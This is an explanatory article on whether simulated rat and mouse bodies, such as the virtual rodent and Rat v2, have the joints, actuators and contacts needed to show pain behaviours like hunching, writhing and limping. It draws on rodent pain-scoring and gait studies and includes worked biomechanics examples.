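# Which pain behaviours simulated animal bodies can express

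## Pain behaviours, brain emulations and simulated bodies

Researchers who study movement build simulated bodies of rats, mice, fruit flies and worms, with joints that move under forces computed by a physics program. Models of real nervous systems now control some of these bodies, and some researchers hope eventually to run a faithful copy of a particular animal's brain in one. If such a copy were in pain, an observer would probably look for the same signs as in a living animal, such as a hunched back, a limp or a half-closed eye. The simulated body can show these signs only if it can make the necessary movements. Whether it can is largely an engineering question that depends on the body's joints, muscles and contact rules.

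### Nociception, pain and behaviour

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, whereas pain is an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) gives the example of phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb that is no longer there to send signals. Conversely, nociception often makes people shift their posture before an injury develops, without their noticing anything.

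Two notes attached to the definition matter for emulations. The first is that "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons", so activity in an emulated rat's damage-sensing neurons would not establish that the rat is in pain. The second is that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal. The 1979 definition had referred to experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, and the task force dropped the phrase because it seemed to require speech. While the new wording was still in draft, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote to the task force that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is. Simulated bodies are relevant to the question of how to tell whether an emulation is in pain.

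Researchers usually assess pain in people by asking them. Animals cannot answer, and for a long time researchers inferred pain in rodents from tests of nociception, in which they heat or press on the animal and time its withdrawal or count its flinches (*Digging deeper into pain*, 2024). Li, Bao and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, argue that such tests capture heightened sensitivity but often miss spontaneous pain, which continues with no outside trigger and makes up much of what patients complain of. Researchers are therefore also interested in what an animal does when no one is applying a stimulus. Six behaviours come up repeatedly, and researchers score all of them in living rodents.

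An animal with a hunched posture lowers its head and arches its back, either at rest or while walking. In *Rat Experimental Model of Myocardial Ischemia/Reperfusion Injury* (2014), observers counted this posture in rats after heart surgery only if it lasted several minutes. They took it as a sign of general distress and scored pain-specific signs separately.

When an animal writhes, it contracts its abdominal muscles and stretches its hind limbs. Researchers usually provoke writhing by injecting dilute acetic acid into the abdomen, and count the bouts. *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models* (Dodds, Fattori and colleagues, 2025) describes mice with experimental endometriosis (growth of tissue like the womb's lining outside the womb) that writhed without an injected irritant, while control mice did not.

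A limping animal spares one limb as it walks. Healthy rodents put about equal weight on their two hind legs, but they shift some weight off a leg with a painful bone. *Primary Bone Tumors and Breast Cancer-Induced Bone Metastases* (2024) explains that a pair of scales under the feet can measure this shift. Other systems film the paw prints and compute stride length and time on the ground. Li and colleagues warn that motor impairment, sedation and anxiety also change how a rodent walks.

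Guarding means holding a hurt part still or keeping it away from load and touch. In *Electroacupuncture ameliorates incisional pain via suppressing IL-33 signaling-related macrophage infiltration* (2026), observers watched an incised foot for one minute in every five over an hour. They scored the foot 0 if it bore full weight, 1 if it only touched the mesh floor, and 2 if it was held clear of the floor, then added the scores for a total between 0 and 24.

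Wound tending is licking or grooming directed at the damaged part. *Transient receptor potential ankyrin 1 in spinal cord dorsal horn* (2014) uses a scale for rats on which a paw pressed normally on the floor scores 0, a raised paw 4 and a licked paw 5, the highest score. Wound licking is also one of the signs trained staff look for at the cage after surgery, according to *GrimACE* (2026). However, Dodds and colleagues note that healthy mice lick their bellies too, and that an untrained observer can mistake ordinary grooming for a response to pain.

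Grimacing is a change of facial expression. Observers separately score its action units, which are single changes such as narrowing of the eye or a shift in the ears, cheeks or whiskers. The rodent grimace scales are more than ten years old, and researchers have since adapted them to at least ten mammal species.

Observers also record what an animal stops doing. Rodents with persistent pain do less burrowing, nest building and feeding, and painkillers tend to restore these activities. A simulated animal can be tested this way only if it performs the activity, such as burrowing, when uninjured. The six behaviours above test a body more directly, because each one requires a particular movement or posture.

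### What a brain emulation is, and why it gets a body

A brain emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce a particular nervous system from its measured wiring and cell properties. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish the two terms more sharply, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They say a simulation need only match its target's outputs, while an emulation must match them by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

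The same contrast applies to pain behaviour. A virtual rat's limp is interesting evidence when the emulated circuits take weight off the leg for the same reasons that a real rat's circuits do. An animator could also make the virtual rat limp by replaying the joint angles of a lame rat. That limp might fool an expert, but it would carry no information about any brain.

A brain's output goes largely to muscles, and much of its input depends on what those muscles have just done. A brain model running without a body lacks this feedback. Adding a body also lets researchers test the model's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to check a fitted model. Modellers can compare its activity with neural recordings they held back from the fitting, or connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's.

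Brain emulation is much further along for some animals than for others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the roundworm *C. elegans* already reproduce basic behaviours in a closed loop with a simulated body, and that models spanning the fruit fly's brain predict responses in its feeding and grooming circuits. They reserve the term "whole brain" for a model with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. In the mouse, as of September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of wiring was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Almost everything known about scoring pain behaviour comes from rodents, and good simulated rodent bodies exist, but there is no emulated rodent brain to control them. For rats and mice, the question is therefore which pain behaviours a body built today would let a future emulation express.

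### The parts of a body model

A body model is a simulated body made of segments, joints, actuators, sensors and contact rules, run in a physics engine. A single knee shows how most of these fit together. In *dm_control*, a guide to DeepMind's software for simulated bodies, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) build a simple leg in a few lines of code. The leg has two rigid, capsule-shaped segments, a thigh and a shin, with a hinge joining the shin to the end of the thigh. The hinge gives the knee one degree of freedom, or one independent way to move, so the angle *q* is the only number needed to describe its state.

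An actuator turns a command into force or torque (turning force). The one on this knee accepts a target angle *u* as its command. Together with the damping that the modellers gave the joint, it produces a torque of

τ = 10(*u* − *q*) − 2*v*

where *v* is the speed at which the angle is changing. The first term pulls the knee towards its target, and pulls harder the further away it is. The second resists motion. If the knee is straight and still and the command is a bend of half a radian (about 29 degrees), the torque starts at 5 units and falls as the shin approaches the target. Under a steady load the knee stops a little short, at the angle where 10(*u* − *q*) balances the load.

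The range of a joint is the span of angles it may take. Tassa and colleagues set no range for their knee, so the shin can swing forwards as freely as backwards, which would be a serious injury in a rat. A modeller copying a real animal adds a lower and an upper limit. These limits matter for pain behaviour because the simulated body can't adopt some of the animal's postures if they are too tight, and can adopt postures that no animal could if they are missing.

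Contact rules determine which shapes push against each other when they meet, and with how much friction. A foot presses on the floor because both have collision shapes and the rules let them interact. A paw would pass through a flank if the rule for that pair were switched off.

MuJoCo, the physics engine used for this leg and many of the animal models, turns all this into motion in small time steps. In each step it works out the effects of the current angles and speeds, adds the forces that depend on the commands, and computes the next angles and speeds. It uses reduced coordinates, which means it describes a jointed figure by its joint angles instead of tracking every segment as a free object. So if a body is made of rigid segments and the modeller gave the eyelid no joint, the simulation has no variable for how far the eye is open, and no command from any brain can change it.

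Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, built a complete animal of this sort from measurements of laboratory rats, with 38 controlled degrees of freedom. Its sensors report joint angles and speeds, the direction of upright, and touch at the paws, and a small camera on the head supplies vision. The researchers shaped the collision bodies around a skeleton and covered them with a skin that they call "purely cosmetic". The skin makes the figure look like a rat but takes no part in the physics, so seeing a face on the screen does not mean that any part of it can move.

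The last part is the controller, the program or network that turns brain signals or goals into actuator commands. Merel and colleagues used an artificial neural network, which learned by trial and error to jump gaps, forage in a maze, climb out of a bowl and tap a ball twice with a set delay between taps. It also came to rear, run and spin much as rats do, though its movements differed in detail. None of the four tasks rewarded taking weight off a sore leg.

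### Five conditions for a visible pain behaviour

A simulated body can show a given pain behaviour only if all of the following hold.

1. Some part of the body can move in the required way, within its range.
2. An actuator can drive that movement.
3. The physics engine simulates the contacts that the behaviour needs.
4. A route runs from the emulated neurons to that actuator.
5. Someone or something can register the result.

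The first two conditions are easy to confuse because a part that has a joint usually has an actuator too. The virtual rat's neck, spine and tail are exceptions. They have many joints, but simulated tendons move several of them at once, so the body can physically reach some shapes that no command will produce. The third condition doesn't matter for grimacing, which needs no contact. It matters most for wound tending, which requires a mouth or paw to touch the injured spot, and for limping, which depends on how hard each foot presses on the ground.

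A body can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model in which looming shapes activate the neurons for escape. The model is connected to a fly body whose controllers do not yet include escape, so the signal has no effect on the legs.

The fifth matters because some scoring methods rely on visible features that a simulation leaves out. In the foot-guarding score above, the observer knows that a foot is bearing full weight because the mesh blanches or distorts the wound. Cosmetic simulated skin does not blanch, but little is lost, because the engine already computes the force between foot and floor more exactly than an observer could judge it. For writhing, Dodds and colleagues recommend filming from below through a transparent floor, and a simulation allows this view because its camera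 can be placed anywhere. Grimacing, however, cannot be scored if the model has no facial movement.

All five conditions assume that the emulated brain has a suitable pain signal, meaning neural activity that would lead to the behaviour in the living animal. Whether a given emulation has such activity depends on the brain model, and whether the activity comes with felt pain is a further question. Meeting all five conditions makes limping possible but does not guarantee it, because a badly tuned controller might still produce a stumble that nobody would recognise as a limp.

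A failed condition also means different things in different species. Rats narrow their eyes in pain, so a rat model without movable eyelids cannot show a sign of pain that a living rat would. A modeller could add the eyelids. A worm model that cannot limp is accurate in that respect, because worms have no legs, and adding legs would make the model worse. An observer has to look for whatever worms do instead.

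## The skeletons of the simulated rat and mouse, and whether they can hunch or writhe

Hunching and writhing are mainly movements of the trunk. The simulated rats and mice were built mostly to walk, run and reach, and they have more detailed legs than backs. So whether they can hunch or writhe depends largely on a few joints between the ribs and the pelvis, and on which parts of the belly were left out.

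### The virtual rodent of 2019

The virtual rodent that Merel and colleagues built is still the usual starting point for simulating a whole rat. To set its proportions, they dissected two female Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain, and weighed the parts. The parts totalled 291 grams on average, including 181.5 grams for the torso. They also measured body segment lengths with calipers, mostly over the skin of anaesthetised rats.

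These lengths are more reliable for the back than for the neck. Rat 62 appears twice in the table, measured once over the skin and once on the dissected bones. The two measurements of the distance from its thoracic vertebrae (the ones that carry ribs) to its sacral vertebrae (the ones joined to the pelvis) agree fairly well, at 73.1 mm over the skin and 68.8 mm on the bone. The distance from its head to its thoracic vertebrae was 48.6 mm over the skin and 71.2 mm on the bone, perhaps because the neck was bent differently the second time. The worked example below uses the average thoracic-to-sacral distance, 68 mm.

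The appendix on measurements covers only masses and lengths, so the modellers had to find some other way to choose how far each joint can turn, how stiff it is and how strongly muscles can pull on it. The appendix also treats the spine as two long pieces and gives no lengths for single vertebrae. The general size of the simulated back is therefore well supported, but its flexibility is largely the modellers' judgement.

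Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, give this body 74 degrees of freedom, 38 of them controllable. Most of the difference between the two numbers comes from the tendon-driven neck, back and tail. The tail alone has 28 segments. Nearly every leg joint has its own command.

Their study is also the best available evidence on which postures the body can reach. They filmed freely moving rats with six cameras for 607 hours in total, tracked 23 landmarks on each animal, and fitted the simulated skeleton to the landmarks frame by frame. They then trained networks to reproduce the movements by applying torques at the 38 actuators. The virtual rats reproduced walking, rearing, grooming and scratching, including movements from footage that was not used in training.

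Other researchers have since built tools around the same rat. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned the fitting and imitation steps into a general software package. It uses the whole body of the rat but only an arm for the mouse. The *DeepMind Control Locomotion* part of EnvPool, a library for running many simulations at once, includes four tasks for the rat, each with 38 commands.

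### Rat v2

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues built the most recent revision, Rat v2, to test a model of the spinal circuits for walking (*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, 2026). Rat v2 still has 38 commands in total, distributed as follows, counting both sides of the body.

| Part of the body | What the commands do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Raise or lower the head on the first vertebra; open the jaw | 2 |
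| Neck | Extend, bend sideways, twist | 3 |
| Forelimbs | Move the shoulder blade (3 ways) and shoulder (2 ways); extend the elbow, wrist and fingers | 16 |
| Trunk | Extend, bend sideways and twist the lower back | 3 |
| Hindlimbs | Move the hip (3 ways); extend the knee, ankle and toes | 12 |
| Tail | Extend, bend sideways | 2 |

The legs get 28 of the 38 commands and the trunk gets three. All three act on the lumbar spine, the stretch between the ribs and the pelvis, and none on the thorax, so an emulated brain cannot bend the rat's upper back. If a modeller included a passive joint there, it would bend under a load, but the brain could not control it.

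Several of the changes from the 2019 body affect posture. Bhattasali and colleagues reset the joint limits and made them unequal where the real joint turns further one way than the other. This improves the spine, because a rat can round its back much further than it can hollow it. They also flipped the axes of the lumbar joints, so that a positive command extends the back upwards and the brain has to send a negative one to hunch.

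The 2019 body's actuators took target angles as commands, while Rat v2's take torques. A separate software layer between the brain model and the body can translate other kinds of command into torque. One version of this layer imitates opposing pairs of muscles, which is important for guarding. Some versions include a spring-like pull towards a chosen angle, which matters for hunching because the brain model can then hold a posture by keeping its command steady. With raw torque commands, the brain model has to keep correcting the posture itself.

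When Bhattasali and colleagues compared the trained rat with living rats, they focused on the legs, looking at step timing, forces under the right hind foot, and joint angles in the right hind and fore limbs. They also ran the training with some joints restricted. Restricting the sideways and twisting movements of the limbs made the rat walk much worse. Restricting the lumbar joints had less effect, probably because the rest of the body compensated. Good walking is therefore weak evidence that the spine is modelled correctly.

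### The mouse

The main whole-body mouse model, described by Ramalingasetty and colleagues in *A whole-body musculoskeletal model of the mouse* (2021), has joints between all the bones, including those of the spine, head and tail. However, it has muscles only in the forelimbs and hindlimbs. These are Hill-type muscles, meaning that the force of each depends on how strongly it is activated, how long it is and how fast it is shortening.

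The same group later connected the mouse to simulated spinal circuits. According to Bhattasali and colleagues, that version's muscles attach at measured points, and sensory signals from its muscles, tendons and skin feed back into low-level reflexes. It learned to trot at fixed speeds. The mouse's legs are therefore much closer to a real animal's than those of either version of the rat.

The simulated mouse's spine has the joints it needs to hunch, but the model has no back or belly muscles to bend them. If a modeller leaves the spinal joints loose, the weight of the trunk will make the back sag between the shoulders and hips, the opposite of a hunch. If the modeller stiffens the joints with springs, the back will keep the curve the springs give it, whether or not the emulated mouse is in pain. The leg muscles could bend the spine a little by pushing the hips towards the shoulders, but this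 would be hard to control.

Adding torque actuators to the mouse's spine would be quick and would probably be enough for hunching. The trunk would then be modelled more crudely than the legs. That seems acceptable if the aim is to see a posture, but less so if the aim is to connect emulated motor neurons to the muscles they drive in a real mouse.

### What a tendon does to the shape of the back

Rats have six lumbar vertebrae, with muscles that attach at many points along them. The simulated rat has one command for rounding or hollowing this whole region. The command sets a force *f* in a tendon that crosses several joints. At joint *i*, the tendon produces a torque

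τᵢ = *r*ᵢ*f*

where *r*ᵢ is the leverage that the tendon has there. Suppose each joint also has a springy stiffness *k*ᵢ, and nothing else is pushing on it. The joint then comes to rest at the angle where the spring balances the tendon:

*q*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ*f* / *k*ᵢ

If the brain doubles *f*, every angle doubles. The ratio between any two angles depends only on leverage and stiffness, which the modeller chose. The brain therefore controls how far the back bends but not how the bend is spread along it, so it cannot bend one vertebra and leave its neighbour straight. Outside forces can still alter the shape. The animal's weight will bend some joints more than others, and if one joint reaches its limit, the rest can keep bending.

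An example shows how much difference this makes to a hunch. It divides the 68 mm of back into five rigid 13.6 mm pieces connected by four joints. The real spine has more joints, but four are enough to show the effect. The front two joints represent the thorax and the rear two the lower back. The arch is measured from a straight line between the two ends of the back.

| Bend at each joint, front to rear | Height of the arch | Distance of the highest point from the pelvis end |
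|---|---|---|
| 15°, 15°, 15°, 15° | 10 mm | 32 mm |
| 0°, 0°, 30°, 30° | 12 mm | 23 mm |
| 0°, 0°, 20°, 20° | 8 mm | 25 mm |
| 0°, 0°, 10°, 10° | 4 mm | 27 mm |

The top row shows a back that bends evenly, forming a smooth dome that is highest in the middle. In the second row, the thorax is rigid and only the lower back bends. The total bend is 60 degrees in both rows, and the second arch is slightly higher, but its peak is closer to the hips and the front 41 mm of the back is straight. A living rat's ribs also stiffen its upper back, so its real hunch is probably somewhere between these two.

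A back with a rigid thorax can therefore still arch visibly, but each lumbar joint has to bend further, so the limits on those joints matter. In this simplified back, the arch grows by about 4 mm for every 10 degrees that each of the two lumbar joints is allowed to bend. The hunch would be obvious with limits of 30 degrees, but an observer could easily miss it under the cosmetic skin if the limits were 10 degrees.

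The list of changes in Rat v2 gives no angles for the new limits. Anyone with the model file can check how far the lower back can flex by adding up the flexion limits of all the joints that the lumbar tendon crosses. A better check is to fix the pelvis, send the largest flexion command and measure how high the back rises, because this also tests whether the actuator is strong enough. The load is small. If the torso is treated as an evenly loaded beam resting on its two ends, 68 mm apart, gravity produces a bending moment of about 0.015 newton-metres in the middle. Bhattasali and colleagues set the maximum forces from the stiffness and limits of the joints, so presumably the lumbar actuator can at least overcome the stiffness of the joints it moves.

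In a living rat, motor neurons at different levels of the spinal cord control different parts of the back muscles. An emulation that reproduced these neurons would have a separate output for each level, but the simulated body takes only one command, so someone would have to combine the outputs into a single number. If a rat with one sore vertebra stiffened its back only around that spot, the combined number would not show that the stiffening was local.

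When small mammals run, the spinal joints nearer the head tend to flex and extend slightly earlier than those nearer the tail. In the simulation, a single command reaches all the lumbar joints at once, so any delay between them has to come from the mechanics of the body.

Feedback to the brain is equally coarse. The brain receives one position, one speed and one torque for each of Rat v2's 38 controlled movements, so its input includes how far the lower back as a whole has flexed but not the angle of each vertebra.

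### Can the rat hunch?

Rat v2 has a command for each part of a resting hunch. The neck and head commands lower the head, the lumbar command rounds the back, and the hip, knee, ankle, shoulder and elbow commands bring the feet under the body. The trunk also has commands for bending sideways and twisting, so the rat can curl towards discomfort on one side.

The imitation results give some reason to think the joint limits are wide enough. A rat grooming itself often sits on its haunches with its back well rounded, and Aldarondo and colleagues found that their virtual rats copied grooming accurately, including the position of the back. This evidence is indirect, because they used the 2019 body and Bhattasali and colleagues have since reset the limits, though to match real anatomy better. The 23 landmarks also had to cover the head, all four legs and the trunk, so only a few can have been on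 the back, too few to reliably distinguish a smooth dome from a hump over the hips.

The simulated rat can probably hunch recognisably, though its upper back would look too flat. That would probably be good enough for an observer who is only asked whether the back is arched, but perhaps not for someone who has spent years looking at sick rats, or for a computer program trained on the outlines of real rats.

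Hunching while walking is somewhat harder. A healthy rat's back flexes and extends with each stride, and in a hunched walk it keeps doing so around a more flexed average posture. The joints need enough range for both the hunch and the stride. Suppose a lumbar joint swings 10 degrees either side of its average position during a stride, and the hunch flexes that average by 20 degrees. The joint must then be able to flex by 30 degrees. If it can only flex by 20, it will reach that limit on every stride, and the gait will look jerky because of the joint limit rather than the emulated brain.

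Short simulations could also hide a hunch that the body is able to make. In the heart-surgery study described earlier, observers counted a hunched posture only if it lasted several minutes. The rodent tasks in EnvPool last 20 or 30 seconds, and Aldarondo and colleagues ran their virtual rats on film cut into 50-second pieces. No rat in these simulations could count as hunched by that standard. An observer who notices this problem can fix it by running the simulation for longer.

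The choice of controller can also limit the rat's posture. The walking controller that Bhattasali and colleagues built for Rat v2 uses the 31 of 38 commands that move the limbs and trunk, and holds the head, neck and tail near their normal positions. With this controller, a rat could round its back but could not hang its head. Bhattasali and colleagues list postural adjustments among the behaviours that extra spinal and brainstem circuits might add later.

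Even a perfect hunch would be fairly weak evidence of pain, since rats also hunch when they are cold or unwell. The signs of abdominal pain are more specific, but the simulated bodies reproduce them less well.

### Writhing

In the acetic acid test, the acid irritates the lining of the abdomen, and the researcher typically counts writhes for 20 or 30 minutes. A drug that relieves pain should reduce the count. A writhing animal tightens its belly, stretches its hind legs, and lengthens and often twists its trunk.

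The simulated rat has no abdominal lining to irritate and no sensors in its abdomen, since its touch sensors are all in the paws. To run the writhing test, a researcher would have to skip the acid injection and directly activate the emulated neurons that normally carry signals from the abdomen. This is a reasonable substitute if the emulation includes those neurons. The dose would be hard to set, because matching a pattern of activity to a given amount of acid would require recordings from living animals.

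If the brain responded as a real one does, the body could carry out part of the movement. The hip, knee, ankle and toe commands can stretch the hind legs backwards. The three lumbar commands can straighten, bend and twist the lower back. The trunk is made of rigid pieces and can't get longer, but straightening a curved back moves the shoulders away from the hips. In the worked example above, an evenly arched back measures 63 mm from end to end, and straightening it adds almost 5 mm.

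The simulated body cannot tighten its abdomen, because it has no abdominal wall to pull inwards and no soft organs to squeeze. Merel and colleagues weighed the liver, stomach and intestines, which came to 48.5 grams, about a sixth of the animal's weight. In the simulation, organs like these only add to the weight of rigid segments.

The lack of a visible abdominal contraction is a serious omission, because observers rely heavily on it to recognise a writhe. Healthy rats also lengthen their trunks and extend their hind legs when they stretch, for example after waking, so without the contraction a simulated writhe and a simulated stretch could look almost identical. An observer might still tell them apart by frequency, since a rat that stretches thirty times in half an hour probably has something wrong with it. But researchers would have to check this new test against living animals before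 relying on it.

Muscle relaxants and sedatives can lower the count in the writhing test without relieving pain, because they make the animal less able or less inclined to contract its muscles. Researchers who use the test on a new drug therefore also have to check that the animals can still move normally. A simulated rat body without abdominal muscles is like a rat on a very strong muscle relaxant, so we could learn almost nothing about the emulated brain from a count of zero.

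The simulated mouse is less able to writhe than the rat, though researchers often run this test on mice. Its hind-limb muscles could stretch the legs, probably more realistically than the rat's torque actuators do. But it has no abdominal wall and no muscles to straighten or twist the trunk. An emulated mouse in that body would kick its legs out behind it without moving its back, and few observers would call that a writhe.

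Adding a simple belly to either animal looks feasible. A modeller could attach a plate under the trunk on a sliding joint and use one actuator to pull it towards the spine, visibly narrowing the animal's outline. This would add a single degree of freedom, but it would not reproduce how the real muscles also bend the trunk and raise the pressure inside it. A deformable belly would reproduce both effects better, but soft materials are hard to represent in engines designed for rigid bodies, and they slow the simulation down.

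### Signs of pain after abdominal surgery

Observers who watch rats after abdominal surgery also look for several briefer signs. One is back arching, in which the rat briefly pushes its back upwards, rather like a cat. This is the easiest of these signs for the simulated rat to produce, because it uses the same lumbar command as hunching, along with some straightening of the legs, and doesn't have to be held. The controllers that Aldarondo and colleagues trained issue new commands 50 times a second, which is fast enough for this movement.

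Another pain behaviour is belly pressing, in which the rat flattens its abdomen against the floor. The legs have to fold and the lower back has to straighten or hollow slightly, and Rat v2 has commands for these movements. The underside of the trunk also needs a collision shape that reaches the floor before the legs reach the limit of their range. The physics engine can then compute how hard the belly is pressing, but the emulated brain would receive no touch signal from it. If rats press their bellies down because the pressure feels better, an emulated rat would get no relief and might stop sooner or keep trying longer than a real rat. Some training rules also end an episode when the body lies down, which would cut the behaviour short.

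Twitches are more difficult. In a living rat, these are sudden contractions of muscle along the back or flank, often while the animal is otherwise resting. The simulated rat could jerk its whole lower back with a short pulse through the lumbar tendon. A pulse of a tenth of a second would take five commands, so the control is fast enough. But the pulse would move the entire trunk, and an observer expects a small, local movement.

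The skin in these models cannot ripple unless the bones move. Bhattasali and colleagues made the skin for Rat v2 by drawing a surface from reference pictures of Long-Evans rats and linking each point on it to nearby parts of the skeleton. The shape of the skin therefore depends entirely on the positions of the bones, so filming the animal from below would give no information about the belly beyond the joint angles.

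For a similar reason, Rat v2 cannot show raised fur, another common sign that a rodent is unwell. It comes in three coats, grey, black-hooded and cinnamon, but each is a pattern coloured onto the surface, with no hairs to raise. A modeller could make the coat look rougher whenever the neurons that control the hair muscles became active. This would show what those neurons were doing, but a light triggered by the same neurons would give about as much information.

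## Limping and taking weight off a sore limb

The simulated rats and mice are better equipped to limp than to hunch or writhe, because limping depends mostly on the legs and feet. The physics engine already computes the forces and timings that make up a limp. It is harder to find something that would make a simulated animal favour one leg.

### How a limp moves weight around

A limping animal keeps its sore foot on the ground for a smaller part of each stride, and usually presses down less hard while the foot is there. The duty factor measures the first of these changes:

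*D* = stance time / stride time

Duty factor is stance time (how long a foot stays on the ground) divided by stride time (the time from one landing of that foot to the next). In *Kinematic and dynamic gait compensations in a rat model of lumbar radiculopathy*, Allen, Shamji and colleagues (2011) measured a duty factor of about 0.72 in both hind legs of healthy rats.

The ground has to hold the animal up whether or not it limps. At a steady pace, the average upward force on the four feet over a whole stride equals the animal's weight *W*. If *F*ᵢ is the average force on foot *i* while it is on the ground, then

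*D*₁*F*₁ + *D*₂*F*₂ + *D*₃*F*₃ + *D*₄*F*₄ = *W*

If one of these four products falls, at least one of the others has to rise.

Researchers often summarise the difference between two legs as a symmetry index. *Therapeutic success in fragmented coronoid process disease and other canine medial elbow compartment pathology*, a review of treatments for lame dogs, gives equations for converting between several versions. One of them is

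SI = 100 × (*X*ₛ − *X*ₕ) / ½(*X*ₛ + *X*ₕ)

where *X*ₛ is a measurement from the sore leg, such as its peak force or stance time, and *X*ₕ is the same measurement from the healthy one. The index is 0 if the legs match and −200 if the sore foot never touches the ground. Another version leaves out the ½ and gives a number half as large, so an index means little unless the researcher also gives the formula.

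Suppose a 300 g rat normally carries 75 g on each paw, and its paws are at the corners of a rectangle 80 mm long and 40 mm wide. Its left ankle becomes sore, and it cuts the load on the left hind paw to 30 g. The table gives two ways the other paws could take up the remaining 45 g.

| Paw | Healthy | Sore, body stays centred | Sore, body leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hind (sore) | 75 g | 30 g | 30 g |
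| Right hind | 75 g | 120 g | 105 g |
| Left fore | 75 g | 120 g | 90 g |
| Right fore | 75 g | 30 g | 75 g |
| Total | 300 g | 300 g | 300 g |

If the rat's centre of mass stays over the middle of the rectangle, the two hind paws still carry 150 g between them, and so do the two left paws. The loads on the right hind and left fore paws therefore rise to 120 g each, leaving 30 g on the right forepaw, so the rat rests mainly on one diagonal. In the last column, the rat has moved its centre of mass 4 mm forwards and 4 mm to the right, and the right forepaw keeps its normal load. With this shift, the symmetry index for the hind paws is −111.

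The same reasoning holds approximately for average loads during walking. If the sore foot's duty factor falls from 0.72 to 0.60 as its average load falls from 75 g to 30 g, the force on it during stance drops from about 1.02 to 0.49 newtons. In this example, most of the unloading comes from pressing less hard rather than from the shorter stance.

### Measuring lameness in living rats

Ängeby Möller, Kinert and colleagues (2012), in *Gait Analysis in Rats with Single Joint Inflammation*, used 467 rats in a series of experiments, most of them on a metre-long glass walkway. Light inside the glass escapes where a paw touches it, more brightly where the paw presses harder. A camera below films the prints, and software calculates each paw's share of the total brightness.

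In one experiment, researchers injected carrageenan, a substance that causes inflammation, into rats' left ankle or left knee. The left hind paw's share of the load fell from about 25% to 0.2% in rats with a sore ankle, and to 13.8% in rats with a sore knee. Across the experiments, the load moved mostly to the opposite hind paw and to a lesser extent to the forepaw on the sore side. The load on the other forepaw did not change significantly. This pattern is closer to the leaning rat in the table than to the centred one, so a simulated rat would have to shift its trunk as well as take weight off its foot.

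The gait also depended on which joint was injured. Unlike rats with a sore ankle, rats with a sore knee put the paw down further to the side, apparently to avoid bending the knee. An observer could look for this difference in an emulated rat too.

Ängeby Möller and colleagues also tested painkillers on rats with a sore ankle. Their guarding index is the difference, in percentage points, between the two hind paws' shares. The leaning rat in the table would have an index of 25. The highest dose of diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug, lowered the index from 27.4 to 0, and the highest dose of oxycodone, an opioid, lowered it from 18.9 to 2.5.

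Lameness shows more in walking than in standing. When Ängeby Möller and colleagues scored 24 rats by eye, nine held the sore paw off the floor throughout a crossing, but none did so while standing. *Kinematic and dynamic gait compensations resulting from knee instability in a rat model of osteoarthritis* (Allen, Mata and colleagues, 2012) describes six rats that had a ligament and the cartilage pad cut in one knee. The rats put equal weight on both hind legs when they reared on two scales, but pressed less hard with the operated leg when they walked. Their gait became more uneven over the following two weeks.

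Some limps are too slight to see. In a 2011 study, Allen and colleagues placed tissue from a spinal disc on a nerve root in six rats to imitate a slipped disc. Five days later, the affected hind leg was on the ground for 67.3% of each stride, a measure called the duty factor, compared with 71.4% for the other hind leg. If a stride takes 0.4 seconds, that difference is about 16 milliseconds, or three frames of their high-speed camera. Six more rats had the same operation but also received a drug that blocks an inflammatory signal, and the duty factors of their hind legs were almost equal, at 65.7% and 66.0%. Both figures are lower partly because these rats walked faster, and duty factor falls with speed. Comparing an animal's left and right legs largely avoids this problem.

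### Does gait track pain?

One argument for using gait to measure pain is that a sedative rarely makes a lame animal walk normally. Li and colleagues point out that a drug that only makes rodents drowsy is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for a painkiller, as it can be in the writhing test.

Mogil, Graham and colleagues (2010) argue against it, at least for nerve injuries in mice, in *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking) and dynamic weight bearing*. They cut two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve on one side in mice from 22 inbred strains. Every strain became more sensitive to a nylon filament pressed against the paw and put less weight on that paw when walking. But the increase in a strain's sensitivity did not correlate significantly with the change in its gait (the correlation was −0.28). Gait was worst on the first day and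 then partly recovered, while sensitivity peaked on day four and stayed at that level.

Mogil and colleagues then gave injured mice morphine, gabapentin (a drug for nerve pain) or an anaesthetic cream on the paw. All three returned the paw's sensitivity to normal, but none improved the gait. The mice may have limped because the surgery also cuts nerve fibres that drive muscles in the lower leg and paw, leaving those muscles unable to work properly. *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors proposed as indicators of pain* (Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues, 2017) supports this explanation. Mice with the same injury fell off a rotating rod sooner than control mice, and a different painkiller again reduced their sensitivity without changing how hard they pressed with the paw.

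The disagreement looks smaller when inflammation and nerve damage are considered separately. *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions under different social housing conditions* (2016) links gait changes to pain after inflammation but to motor problems after nerve injury. The results of giving painkillers to rats with inflamed ankles fit this view. *Sex-dependent effects of the targeted nerve growth factor mutation* (2024) also fits, because mice with a mutated form of nerve growth factor, a protein involved in pain signalling, kept their normal gait after an injection that made other mice lame.

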